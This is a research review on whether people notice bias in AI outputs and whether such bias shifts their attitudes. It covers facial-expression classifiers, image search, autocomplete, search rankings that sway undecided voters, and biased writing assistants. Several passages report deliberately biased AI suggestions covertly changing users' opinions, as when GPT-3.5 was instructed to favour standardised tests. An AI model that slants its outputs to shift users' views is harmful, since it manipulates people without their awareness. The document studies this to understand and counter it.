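Users might also spot a problem in a system's training data if the company shows it to them. Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested this in three online experiments with 769 people (*Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, 2025). They built 12 versions of a prototype that classified facial expressions and showed participants pictures from its supposed training data. In one version, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black. A system trained on such pictures could learn to treat race as a sign of mood.

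Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the three experiments. In the first, race was unevenly spread across the happy and unhappy pictures. In the second, a racial group could be missing, so participants might see only white faces in both categories. The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants and used five sets of pictures: happy white and unhappy Black faces, the reverse, all white faces, all Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. The last set was the control, and the reversed set let researchers check whether people object to any link between race and emotion or only to some.

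Participants said whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most reported no bias. They judged the system by its performance. When it classified white faces correctly but made mistakes with Black faces, participants did perceive racial bias and paid little attention to the training pictures.

Sundar takes the result to mean that people failed to see a link between race and emotion that was in plain view, but the question they were asked does not quite establish that. Someone could notice that all the unhappy faces were Black, assume that the software looks only at mouths and eyes, and answer that it treats everyone equally. An open question about the pictures, before any question about the system, would have distinguished people who missed the skew from people who saw it but did not understand its consequences. The paper itself draws a narrower and better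 supported conclusion, that showing people the make-up of the training data is not an effective way to tell them that a system is biased.

People do pay some attention to such information. In an earlier experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled it, led participants to expect a fairer system and trust it more. Visible diversity can apparently reassure users, even though its absence does little to alarm them. If so, a company gains more trust by showing diverse training data than it loses by showing data that lacks diversity.

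### Image searches, image generators and recommenders

In *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018) initially hid the purpose of their experiment by asking people in Britain, the United States and India for keywords to describe grids of nine pictures. They then revealed that the pictures came from Google and which query had produced them. Participants rated the results from 1 (extremely subjective) to 7 (extremely objective), and the researchers counted ratings of 4 or below as "not objective".

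One query, "hot air balloon", had nothing to do with gender. If its rate serves as the false-alarm rate, the correction for guessing gives these results for the 280 people in the analysis:

| Query | Gender mostly shown | Rated not objective | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot air balloon | None | 28 (10%) | – |
| Smart person | Men | 70 (25%) | 17% |
| Aggressive person | Men | 59 (21%) | 12% |
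| Warm person | Women | 92 (33%) | 25% |
| Anxious person | Women | 60 (21%) | 13% |

These rates are lower than in the German experiment and may still be too high. A participant could call the "warm person" pictures subjective without having thought about gender, because whether somebody looks warm is a matter of opinion, unlike whether something is a balloon. A "warm person" grid with as many men as women would have been a better control than the balloons.

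Evidence on image generators comes mainly from interviews. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people to describe or sketch what they expected from prompts such as "a photo of a French person", then showed them pictures without saying that AI had made them. Participants talked about backgrounds, poses, expressions and clothes. They rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity in their expectations unless it was very prominent in the images. Exceptions included a participant who said of the pictures of "a beautiful person", "There's no male depictions". The interviewers invited comments on stereotypes, so some of what participants noticed was prompted. The study also had no control images, so it cannot measure how often people notice bias.

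Stereotyped pictures often matched what the participants had imagined. Participants preferred versions designed to be less stereotyped in 47 percent of 153 comparisons and the original pictures in 43 percent. Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson found a stronger preference for stereotyped images in their 2015 research on image searches for occupations. According to Pacific Standard's *Image Searches Misrepresent Women in the Workplace*, people rated search results as higher in quality when the researchers manipulated them to exaggerate gender bias.

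In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built two programs that suggested a college major from a person's Facebook likes. One relied on the choices of people of the same gender, and the other removed gender patterns from the data with no loss of accuracy. More than 200 students tried them and on average preferred the biased one. This shows that complaints are an unreliable sign of bias, because users may prefer the biased output. The study measured acceptance, so it does not show whether the students recognised the stereotypes.

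### What the Google autocomplete experiment measured

Agreeing with a biased statement is also different from noticing its bias. Serrano and colleagues turned 20 of the Google completions they had collected into statements about men and women, such as "Men suppress their feelings". They mixed these with 20 human-written statements about established facts, such as "Women tend to hold fewer positions of power". In two rounds five days apart, 122 Spanish speakers rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One version of the questionnaire included a notice that AI had generated some of the statements, without identifying which. The other version gave no information about their source.

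The notice did not change people's agreement with the Google statements, which had a median of 3, the midpoint, in both versions. It also did not significantly change how long they took to answer, about 2.9 seconds per statement. But it slowed their answers to the human-written statements by about 0.3 seconds, perhaps because they were wondering which statements came from AI.

Serrano and colleagues tested whether a general notice about AI changes agreement, and found that it doesn't. They conclude that people may examine AI-generated content less closely than human writing, but the experiment only weakly supports this because the notice did not identify any particular statement as AI-generated. A label on each Google statement might have had a different effect.

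The experiment did not test whether participants recognised bias, because nobody asked them about it. Participants agreed more with the factual statements (median 4) than with the Google ones. This could mean that they saw the Google statements as stereotypes, but they might equally have found them less accurate or oddly worded. Someone may agree that men suppress their feelings because they see it as a sad fact about how boys grow up, or disagree because they know men who talk openly about theirs. A median of 3 could also result from a split between people who agreed and people who objected.

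To turn this into a test of whether users notice bias, researchers could show one group the real completions for "men need" and "women need" and another group lists with the stereotypes removed. Both groups would say what they thought of the lists before being asked whether the lists treated men and women differently. The first group's answers would give a hit rate and the second group's a false-alarm rate, as in the German experiment.

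### Why people may not suspect a machine

Rogers reports in *PSU study* that Sundar attributes the Penn State results to the "machine heuristic", a belief that machines are objective and do not make human errors. Participants thought the system was just doing its job, telling happy faces from sad ones, so they did not think about race. Even when it called a smiling Black person unhappy, many treated the mistake as a one-time failure. Experience does not easily correct such a belief, because a person who explains away each error separately never compares the errors between groups.

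Survey answers suggest that many people expect machines to be fairer than humans. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey about hiring and performance reviews. Among people who saw racial and ethnic discrimination as a problem in these areas, 54 percent thought AI would make the process fairer and 13 percent thought it would make things worse. But in another Pew survey, cited by Ding and colleagues, 55 percent said they were extremely or very concerned about AI bias. People can hold both views if they think AI is biased but managers are more so.

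Choi and Chao compared reactions to decisions by AI and by humans in six experiments with 2,794 people. In the first, participants imagined being an intern and having either a human resources manager or an AI system decide their dispute with a colleague. Other experiments involved sharing resources and judging blame at work. When a decision went against them, participants considered it fairer and reacted less negatively if it came from AI. They saw AI as unemotional and therefore less likely to hold something against them. Reminding people that AI can be biased weakened the effect.

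Choi and Chao also argue that a machine's consistency makes it harder to imagine a different outcome. If so, bias would be harder to notice, since suspecting it means asking what the system would have done with another person. But their experiments measured how fair a decision seemed, not whether people could detect a real difference between groups. The Penn State experiments tested detection but presented the classifier as AI in every version, so they had no human decision-maker for comparison. To show that trust in machines causes people to miss bias, researchers would have to give all participants the same skewed scores, telling half that a human recruiter had assigned the scores and half that an AI had.

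Some of the failures to notice bias have simpler explanations that are not specific to AI. In the German experiment, participants had to compare equally qualified men among eight applicants while filling a job. Many might have missed the same pattern in a human colleague's scores. Barve and colleagues' interviews suggest that people can also overlook stereotyped results because they look normal, which would be equally true of pictures chosen by a person.

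### Which users notice more

The best evidence that members of a disfavoured group notice more bias comes from the third Penn State experiment. Black participants were more likely than white participants to perceive racial bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. If they were just more inclined to suspect AI of racism, they should have reported more bias with every set of pictures, including the control set. The pattern fits better with sensitivity to negative portrayals of their own group. However, this was one experiment on one kind of system, and Black participants did not stand out in the same way when the pictures included no Black people.

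If the result extends to hiring, the people most likely to spot a bias are often the applicants, who see at most their own result. Employers could have members of affected groups help review the rankings, but the experiment gives no reason to expect them to catch every bias.

Evidence on gender is weaker. Otterbacher and colleagues controlled for age, country, experience and attitudes, and found that a participant's gender predicted the rating for only one of the five queries, "warm person". Serrano and colleagues found no consistent difference between men and women, but they measured agreement, and only 32 of their participants were women. Talukdar and Salmani compared male and female students' answers about AI and found no difference that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Only 28 of those students were women, so the survey could easily have missed a real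 difference.

In the image-search study, participants' attitudes were a better predictor than their gender of whether they noticed bias. Otterbacher and colleagues measured hostile sexism, which is antipathy towards women, and benevolent sexism, which is a favourable but traditional view of them. People who scored higher on benevolent sexism were less likely to say that the "smart person" and "warm person" results were not objective. Each extra point was associated with roughly 54 percent lower odds of saying so for "smart person" and 40 percent lower odds for "warm person". Benevolent sexism did not predict ratings of the balloons, which counts against the idea that these participants trusted all search results more. However, there were only 28 critical ratings of the balloons, so a modest link could have gone undetected. Hostile sexism did not predict any of the ratings, even for "anxious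 person", where Otterbacher and colleagues had thought it might.

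## Whether biased outputs shift attitudes, and whether noticing protects

Two people can look at ten pictures of managers, nine of them men, and both miss the imbalance, yet one may come away slightly surer that managers are men while the other's view stays the same. Asking them whether they saw a bias won't reveal this difference, so researchers have to measure the change in attitude separately.

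### How to measure a shift

In the usual experiment, researchers ask people for their opinion, show them biased outputs and ask again. Suppose average support for a policy rises from 3.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. Part of the rise may have nothing to do with the bias, because people often change their minds after reading about a topic. A control group that reads balanced material shows how much opinions change without the bias. If its average rises from 3.0 to 3.1, the bias accounts for (3.5 − 3.0) − (3.1 − 3.0) = 0.4 points. Researchers who assign people to groups at random can also skip the first question and compare only the final answers, since the groups should start out alike.

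Researchers separately ask participants how influenced they felt, with a question such as "How much did the suggestions affect your view?" This question has to come after the final attitude question, or participants will guess what the experiment is about. If their answers do not match the measured shift, they have misjudged how much the outputs changed their attitudes.

A recruiter might also accept a biased recommendation to save time without believing it. Researchers can distinguish this from learning the system's bias by taking the system away and seeing whether people keep making the same errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports such a test, using a simulated medical task.

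It is harder to test whether noticing a bias protects people from it. Researchers can compare people who noticed with people who didn't, but the two groups may have read different amounts or started with different opinions. Telling a randomly chosen half of the participants about the bias makes the groups comparable, but people who know that a bias exists may still not see it in any particular output.

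### Search rankings and undecided voters

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known results in 2015, from five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. They found that people tend to move towards the side that search results favour, and called this the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in testimony to the US Senate.

In the first experiment, 102 people from the San Diego area read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. Few knew anything about either candidate. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine, which gave everyone the same 30 real results, six to a page, but in different orders. One group saw the results ranked from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an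 order that favoured neither. Afterwards, participants said again whom they would vote for.

Epstein and Robertson's main measure is "vote manipulation power",

(x′ − x)/x,

where x is the number of people in the biased groups who supported the favoured candidate before the search and x′ is the number afterwards. In the first experiment, support rose from 31 to 46 of the 68 people in those groups, and 15/31 is 48.4 percent. This is easy to misread as the share of voters who switched. As a share of all 68 people, support rose by 22 percentage points. The table gives both measures, along with the share of people who showed signs of noticing the bias:

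| Experiment | People in biased groups | Supporters before and after | Vote manipulation power | Rise in percentage points | Showed awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, unmasked | 68 | 31, 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 25% |
| San Diego, light mask | 68 | 30, 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 15% |
| San Diego, heavier mask | 68 | 30, 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 0% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701, 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 8.6% |
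| India, 2014 election | 2,150 | 728, 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 0.5% |

In the second experiment, the researchers masked the bias by swapping the fourth result with the 27th, so that one of the six results on the first page favoured the other candidate. In the third, they swapped the third result with the 28th, which put the exception higher on the page. They used this heavier mask in the large online experiment too.

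Comparing the groups in that experiment with the control group gives a better idea of the effect than comparing support before and after. After searching, 54 percent of the control group supported Gillard, compared with 70 percent of those whose results favoured her and 33 percent of those whose results favoured Abbott. The biased rankings therefore raised her support by 16 points or lowered it by 21.

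The Indian experiment was closer to real life, since its participants were undecided voters in the middle of a national election, and its effect was much smaller. It had no group with balanced results, so its figure rests only on a before-and-after comparison. The Indian voters rated their familiarity with each of the three candidates at about 8 out of 10, while Americans in the online experiment rated theirs with the Australian candidates at about 2. Greater familiarity also went with a smaller shift within the American sample, where the vote manipulation power was 19.3 percent among people who knew the candidates fairly well and 38.7 percent among the rest.

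### Did those who noticed move less?

To avoid prompting participants to think of bias, Epstein and Robertson asked whether anything about the rankings had bothered them and invited those who said yes to explain. They counted participants as aware only if their explanations suggested that the rankings were biased. They acknowledge that this probably missed some people who noticed the bias. The figures also cover only the groups shown biased rankings, so they give hit rates but not the false-alarm rates needed to calculate sensitivity.

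In the online experiment, vote manipulation power was 45.0 percent among the 120 people who showed awareness of the bias and 36.3 percent among the 1,280 who showed none. Epstein and Robertson infer that awareness seemed to strengthen the effect, perhaps because people trust search rankings so much that seeing one candidate on top confirms to them that the candidate is better.

The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The error range for the aware group is 32.4 to 57.6 percent, so chance could easily explain the difference. In India, only ten people showed awareness, and their reported figure of 33.3 percent can represent only one or two extra votes.

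Vote manipulation power can also make people who notice bias look more suggestible, because it measures new supporters as a percentage of existing ones. If a ranking increases support for the favoured candidate from 40 people to 60, the vote manipulation power is 50 percent. In an equally large group with 60 existing supporters, the same gain of 20 gives only 33 percent. People who notice a slant may well be those who already disagree with it, so their group would start with fewer supporters.

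Some evidence for this comes from writing tools. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with software whose suggestions leaned positive or negative. Writers realised that the system was biased when its slant differed from their own opinion, but not when it matched. One person who had seen mostly negative suggestions thought the system knew that the film was bad.

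The online experiment does show that people who noticed the bias still moved a long way towards the favoured candidate. Later experiments are consistent with this. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) uses data from 2016 and repeats the design with 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic they would search for. On whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, support for the favoured view rose by 14.7 percentage points, and 50 percent of people in the biased groups noticed the bias. On whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, the figures were 12.6 points and 38 percent.

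The third topic, whether people are born gay or choose to be, concerns identity. After one search, support for the favoured answer rose from 135 to 159 of 252 people, or 9.5 percentage points, and 29 percent noticed the bias. This topic had both the largest shift and the highest share of people who noticed. Three topics are too few to establish a pattern, and pages with stronger arguments might be both more persuasive and more obviously one-sided. But if noticing gave much protection, shifts would more likely have been smaller on the topics where more people noticed the bias.

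### Reading order or reading matter

A ranking could change opinions in two ways. People might give extra weight to whatever they read first, or they might read mainly the top results and adopt the majority view among those. The first page in the voting experiments heavily favored one side, so either explanation would fit.

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two by showing 364 people a single page of ten results, five on each side of a question such as whether zoos should exist. All participants started with mild views. The most biased order put all five results for one side first, while the least biased order alternated more between the sides. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page.

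After searching, 70 percent of participants changed their answer, and the average change was about one point on a seven-point scale. The size of the change did not differ significantly between the orders. Participants judged the pages about equally diverse whichever order they saw, which suggests they did not notice the bias. Draws and colleagues conclude that order is an unlikely explanation for the search engine manipulation effect. What people read seemed to matter more, since those who clicked on a larger share of supporting pages tended to become more supportive, with a correlation of 0.34.

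The case against an effect of result order is weaker than it looks, because the main test ignored the direction of each change. The average size of the change is one point whether a biased page moves everybody up a point or half the participants move up a point and half move down. In an unplanned analysis, Draws and colleagues also looked at direction. With the most biased order, people who saw the supporting results first moved 0.50 points towards support, and people who saw the opposing results first moved 0.17 points away from it.

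The ranking may have produced this difference mainly by affecting which pages people opened. On average, supporting pages made up 74 percent of clicks when they came first and 32 percent when they came last. Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers from each side, the order made no detectable difference. If rankings do work this way, the remedy would be to get people to read further down, and telling them that the list is biased would help only if it led them to do so.

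### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI system that suggests text as a user writes may lead the user to argue for the position its suggestions favor. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes the first large experiment on this, by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Participants whose assistant was biased toward one answer argued for that answer twice as often as people who wrote without AI, and were significantly more likely to say afterwards that they believed it.

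That left open whether the writing mattered or whether participants had just learned new arguments. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two further experiments to find out, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) gives the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 and could accept each by pressing tab. The researchers had instructed GPT-3.5 to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but got no suggestions. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about several topics, so that the one about testing would not stand out.

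People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes that new information does not fully explain the influence. Writing alongside the suggestions also seems to matter, possibly just because they kept appearing while people were deciding what to say, whereas the list appeared only once, before they began.

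About 30 percent of participants with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. These people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from the rest from the start. But people who disliked standardised tests had more reason to reject arguments for them, which should have made this group look less supportive of testing. It is therefore hard to attribute the shift to who rejected the suggestions. This also means that a company cannot use acceptance rates to measure how much the suggestions influence people.

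In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote, so they were less likely to remember their first answers. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. The opinions of people who used it moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's opinions did not move.

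Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had expected that telling people about the bias would reduce the shift in their attitudes. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

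This is better evidence than the comparison between voters who did and did not notice a bias, because the researchers decided who received the warning. It shows that a general warning does not reliably protect people. Noticing bias may still help, because a person who has read that the assistant is biased may still find each suggestion reasonable when it appears, and so see no reason to resist it. Warnings shown with the biased output, such as alerts beside search results, might work differently.

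### From political opinions to identity

The best-known results concern political candidates and public policy, and they apply only partly to race and gender. The voting and search experiments recruited people who were undecided, whereas most people reading a list of job applicants already have some assumptions about men and women. A system that confirms an existing assumption may affect people differently from one that supplies a new opinion.

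The outputs also differ, because a search result about fracking contains arguments, while a shortlist with few women on it gives users only a pattern from which to draw any conclusion about women. Political experiments also rely on participants reporting their attitudes accurately, which is a safer assumption for fracking than for race. Participants who have become more prejudiced may not admit it or even know it.

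The political experiments make it plausible that biased outputs can shift the attitudes of people who notice no bias in them. They do not show how large the effect on attitudes to race or gender would be, or whether a warning would fail there too. The size of the effect may also differ between writing tools. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which studies predictive text and gender bias, notes earlier evidence that longer suggestions may influence opinions more. An effect measured with 24-word suggestions is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a phone keyboard that offers one word at a time.

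*When Stereotypes GTG* also describes research in which Indian writers who used an AI assistant wrote about their own festivals and foods in more generic or exoticised terms. The assistant changed how they portrayed their culture, but their views of it may have stayed the same.

### Learning from a biased system

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people adopt a system's bias in their own judgements. In one experiment, 120 people watched moving dots and estimated the percentage that moved from left to right. They gave their own answer before seeing an algorithm's, so they could not copy it. One algorithm was always right, and another overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average.

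Participants overestimated by 0.6 points on their own and by 2.7 points while working with the biased algorithm. The increase was small compared with the algorithm's own error, but it appeared within only 30 trials. In a follow-up with 50 people and five times as many trials, the overestimate averaged 5.0 points and grew over the trials.

Participants then rated how much each algorithm had influenced them, from 1 to 7. They rated the accurate algorithm as more influential than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found no difference in the size of the two effects. Because one algorithm made people more biased and the other made them more accurate, the effects had to be converted to a common scale, and two ways of doing this gave the same answer. People therefore underestimated the biased algorithm's influence relative to the accurate one's. The task involved judgements about dots, and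 whether the result holds for judgements about race or gender would need to be tested.

Another of their experiments bears on whether people defer to machines because they are machines. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a second opinion and could change their answer. When the second opinion disagreed with them, the share of answers they changed depended heavily on its label:

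| Actual source | What participants were told | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 17% |
| Another person | AI | 32% |
| Another person | Another person | 11% |

Each row represents only 50 people, but the label had a large effect. Labelling a second opinion as an AI's rather than a person's roughly doubled the share of changed answers when the opinion really came from an AI, and nearly tripled that share when the opinion came from a person. The actual source also mattered, partly because the AI's answers were more consistently biased than people's, which made the bias easier to learn.

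### Generated pictures of financial managers

In their third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager. 85 percent of the results showed white men, but men of all races hold only about 44 percent of these jobs in the United States.

The researchers showed 100 participants sets of six faces, with one man and one woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black). In each of 100 rounds, participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then looked at the generated pictures for 100 rounds, three at a time for a second and a half. The other half looked at fractals, which are abstract geometric patterns. Both groups then repeated the first task.

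People who saw the generated pictures chose white men 38.2 percent of the time, up from 32.4 percent before. In the control group, the share fell slightly, from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The pictures added about 7 percentage points, with a range of uncertainty from 1 to 13. Choices of every other group fell, though the change for white men relative to Asian men was not quite significant.

Participants learned from the pictures even though the researchers had told them that an AI made the images. But the question they answered was about who was likely to hold the job, and a person can believe that most financial managers are white men while thinking that more should be women. The experiment also did not test whether participants noticed the imbalance in the pictures or felt its influence, so it cannot show whether noticing would have protected them.

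In *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (2024), Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had people use Google to look up occupations, some through pictures and others through written descriptions. Afterwards, those who had searched for pictures associated the occupations more strongly with one gender than the other group did. Both groups had looked up the same kinds of jobs, so the difference suggests that pictures convey gender stereotypes more strongly than text does.

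### Recommendations that reinforce or reverse stereotypes

A system's outputs might also weaken a stereotype. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*) tested both possibilities in four experiments with 782 people. For each of 24 photographs of strangers, participants chose the two words from a list of six that best fitted their first impression. Earlier research had measured how strongly people associate each word with men or women. Even before receiving any advice, participants in every group chose more stereotypically male words for men than for women.

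Participants then judged 24 new faces while two of the six words were highlighted, supposedly because an AI had analysed the face and recommended them. The researchers had actually chosen the words in advance. For some participants the recommendations always matched the stereotype, and for others they always contradicted it. Matching recommendations made participants' choices more stereotyped than before. Contradictory ones reversed the pattern, so that participants gave women the more stereotypically male words.

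The second experiment repeated this with 191 people. Participants' choices reflected 46 percent of the bias in recommendations that matched the stereotype and 29 percent of the bias in recommendations that contradicted it. Allan and colleagues conclude that biased advice influences people more when it reinforces a stereotype than when it challenges one.

Part of that gap is built into the measure, which does not subtract participants' initial stereotyping. If they started with a bias equal to 8.5 percent of the bias in the recommendations, and either kind of advice moved them by 37.5 percentage points, reinforcing advice would take them to 46 percent. Challenging advice would take them only to 29 percent, because it would first have to cancel the original 8.5. So the two kinds of advice could have been equally powerful. One sign of real resistance was that participants followed challenging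 advice less often than reinforcing advice when it was about men, though not when it was about women. Even this could partly reflect which words they would have chosen anyway.

In the later experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions around the chosen words. Stereotyping rose or reversed in the same way, and advice that challenged stereotypes was more persuasive with a description than as bare words. Allan and colleagues asked participants at the end for their views on the AI and its recommendations but did not analyse the answers, so the results cannot show whether people who noticed the stereotyping resisted it. The results also do not show a lasting change in attitude, because participants had the advice in front of them each time they made a choice.

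The same limit applies to the experiment closest to a recruiter's work. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen job applicants with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Thinking the recommendations were poor did not reliably protect participants, some of whom were still susceptible.

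Applicants are affected in much the same way whether a recruiter has come to believe the software's bias or is only going along with it, but the remedy differs. Replacing the software should end the problem if recruiters are only going along. Recruiters who have learned the bias may carry it into decisions they make without software.

### How long the effects last, and how realistic they are

Most of these experiments measured attitudes within minutes of the biased output. Williams-Ceci and colleagues do not know whether the shift from a writing assistant lasts for weeks, and Glickman and Sharot do not know whether the biases in their experiments last that long. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that their effect might be temporary, but they speculate that hundreds of biased searches over a campaign would strengthen it, by analogy with repeated advertisements. People might also get used to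 a slant, or encounter opposing views between searches.

Some effects do grow during a session. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants who saw a biased AI's answers called 51 percent of the groups "more sad" in the first block of trials and 61 percent in the last, when the correct figure was 50. This shows that repetition can build up a bias over about 300 trials, but not how much of it would remain the next day.

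The experimental settings also differ from ordinary use, which probably inflates the effects. Epstein and Robertson ranked all 30 results from most favorable to one candidate to most favorable to the other, which a real search engine is unlikely to do. Participants could not consult friends, newspapers or rival websites, and most had no stake in the answer. The shift was much smaller among Indian voters during a real campaign, which suggests that these differences matter.

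Participants may also try to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who answers a question about financial managers, sees 300 pictures of financial managers and then gets the same question again could easily guess the study's purpose. Williams-Ceci and colleagues guarded against this by asking questions on unrelated topics and, in the second experiment, by leaving weeks between the first opinion and the essay.

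Other features of the experiments could make them underestimate the effects. A single session is short compared with years of using the same search engine or keyboard. Epstein and Li's mock search engine also left out search suggestions and answer boxes, each of which increased the shift in their earlier work when it was biased in the same direction as the results.

### Rival explanations

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that three psychological theories could explain why a writing assistant changes attitudes. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people dislike having written something they don't believe, so they adjust their stated belief to match. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly from what they have written. The third theory, biased scanning, is that writing in favour of one side brings its arguments to mind, and those arguments are still the easiest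 to recall when people give their opinions in the survey.

The experiments were not designed to test these theories against each other, but the failure of the warnings is weak evidence for biased scanning. A writer who knows that the assistant is biased has an excuse for a one-sided essay, which should relieve the discomfort of having written it and make the essay a less reliable guide to the writer's own opinion. Both of the first two theories therefore predict that a warning would reduce the shift somewhat. Biased scanning predicts no such reduction, because the arguments come to mind just as easily whether or not the writer trusts their source. This reasoning assumes that participants took the warning seriously while they wrote, which they may not have.

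None of the three theories explains the pictures of financial managers, since nobody in that study wrote anything. Glickman and Sharot describe their participants as learning from a source they had some reason to trust. If a system seems to have better information than you do, it can be rational to update your beliefs to match its output, even if the system turns out to be biased. Epstein and Li offer a related explanation for search engines. They estimate that about 86 percent of searches are for simple facts, and the correct answer is almost always at the top. People learn from this that high-ranking results are true, and then apply the same rule to questions with no single right answer.

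The theories imply different remedies. If people's attitudes shift because they trust the system, evidence that it makes mistakes about a particular group should weaken its influence. If their attitudes shift because one side's arguments come to mind more easily, they need to think of the other side's arguments before deciding, and telling them the system is biased will help little unless it prompts them to do so.

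## Whether explanations help users recognise and correct bias

A general warning did not stop a biased writing assistant from shifting people's attitudes. An explanation might work better because it points to the factors behind a particular output. If a lending program recommends rejecting a woman and its explanation lists her gender as a factor against her, a loan officer has a concrete reason to object.

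The officer may then call the program unfair. She may override it when it is wrong and follow it when it is right. She may also approve men and women at more equal rates. None of these outcomes guarantees the others. An officer can call a program unfair and still follow its recommendation, and one who approves a few more women at random will narrow the gap without getting better at judging who will repay.

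### Loans, gender and women's colleges

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether applicants on the lending site Prosper would repay a loan on time. The loan records were real but did not include gender. The researchers assigned each applicant an invented gender so that 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women had repaid on time. A simple logistic regression model trained on these records learned to rate women as less likely to repay.

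In one version, the model used gender, and in the other it used the applicant's college, with women's colleges such as Bryn Mawr acting as a proxy for gender. Participants saw whichever feature the model used, along with the model's prediction and five other facts, such as the applicant's occupation and the size of the loan. For 206 of the participants, a bar chart also showed how far each feature had pushed the prediction towards "complete" (blue) or "late" (red). The bars were accurate because they came straight from the model's weights, but the model also used nine features that participants never saw.

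Participants first answered questions about their trust in AI and practised the task. They judged ten applicants, then rated whether the AI was fair across genders. The researchers disclosed the bias only after this rating. Participants then judged ten more applicants and rated the AI again.

Each set of ten contained five men and five women. The AI predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time. A lender who accepted only those five would accept 40% of the women and 60% of the men, a demographic parity ratio of about 0.67. The four-fifths rule, from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The researchers applied the rule to lending and told participants in the disclosure that the AI had failed it. The ratio is crude with so few applicants, as accepting one more woman would raise it from 0.67 to 1. The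 researchers therefore averaged it over many participants.

Everyone who saw the college version also learned that software can discriminate through unexpected features. About half of them received a fuller disclosure, with a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The table shows the main changes, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant:

| What changed | Model used | Fairness rating (1 to 5) | Parity ratio | Women's acceptance rate (points) |
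|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation added | Gender | −0.89* | −0.13* | −13* |
| Explanation added | College | +0.11 | −0.10* | −7* |
| Bias disclosed to people with explanations | Gender | −0.01 | +0.09 | +8* |
| Bias disclosed to people with explanations | College | −0.43* | +0.10* | +7* |
| Bias and college associations disclosed to people with explanations | College | −0.66* | +0.16* | +10* |

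When the model used gender, the bar chart helped people recognise the bias. They rated the AI as less fair, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it rose by 33 percentage points. When the model used colleges, the chart did not significantly change either measure. Yet in both versions, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women than people who did not, while the men's acceptance rate did not change significantly. Their decisions were therefore less equal, even when the chart showed that the AI penalised women.

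In the college version, people who saw explanations rated the AI as less fair and made more equal decisions when they were told about its bias, especially if they learned which colleges were associated with women. Without explanations, disclosing the bias did not significantly change how equal people's decisions were.

Combining the explanations with the fuller disclosure mostly offset the harm the explanations had done. In the college version, people given both achieved a ratio only 0.03 higher than people given neither, with a margin of error from 0.04 lower to 0.10 higher. In the gender version, the difference was 0.01. People given both did rate the AI as less fair, by 0.46 points in the college version and 1.01 in the gender version.

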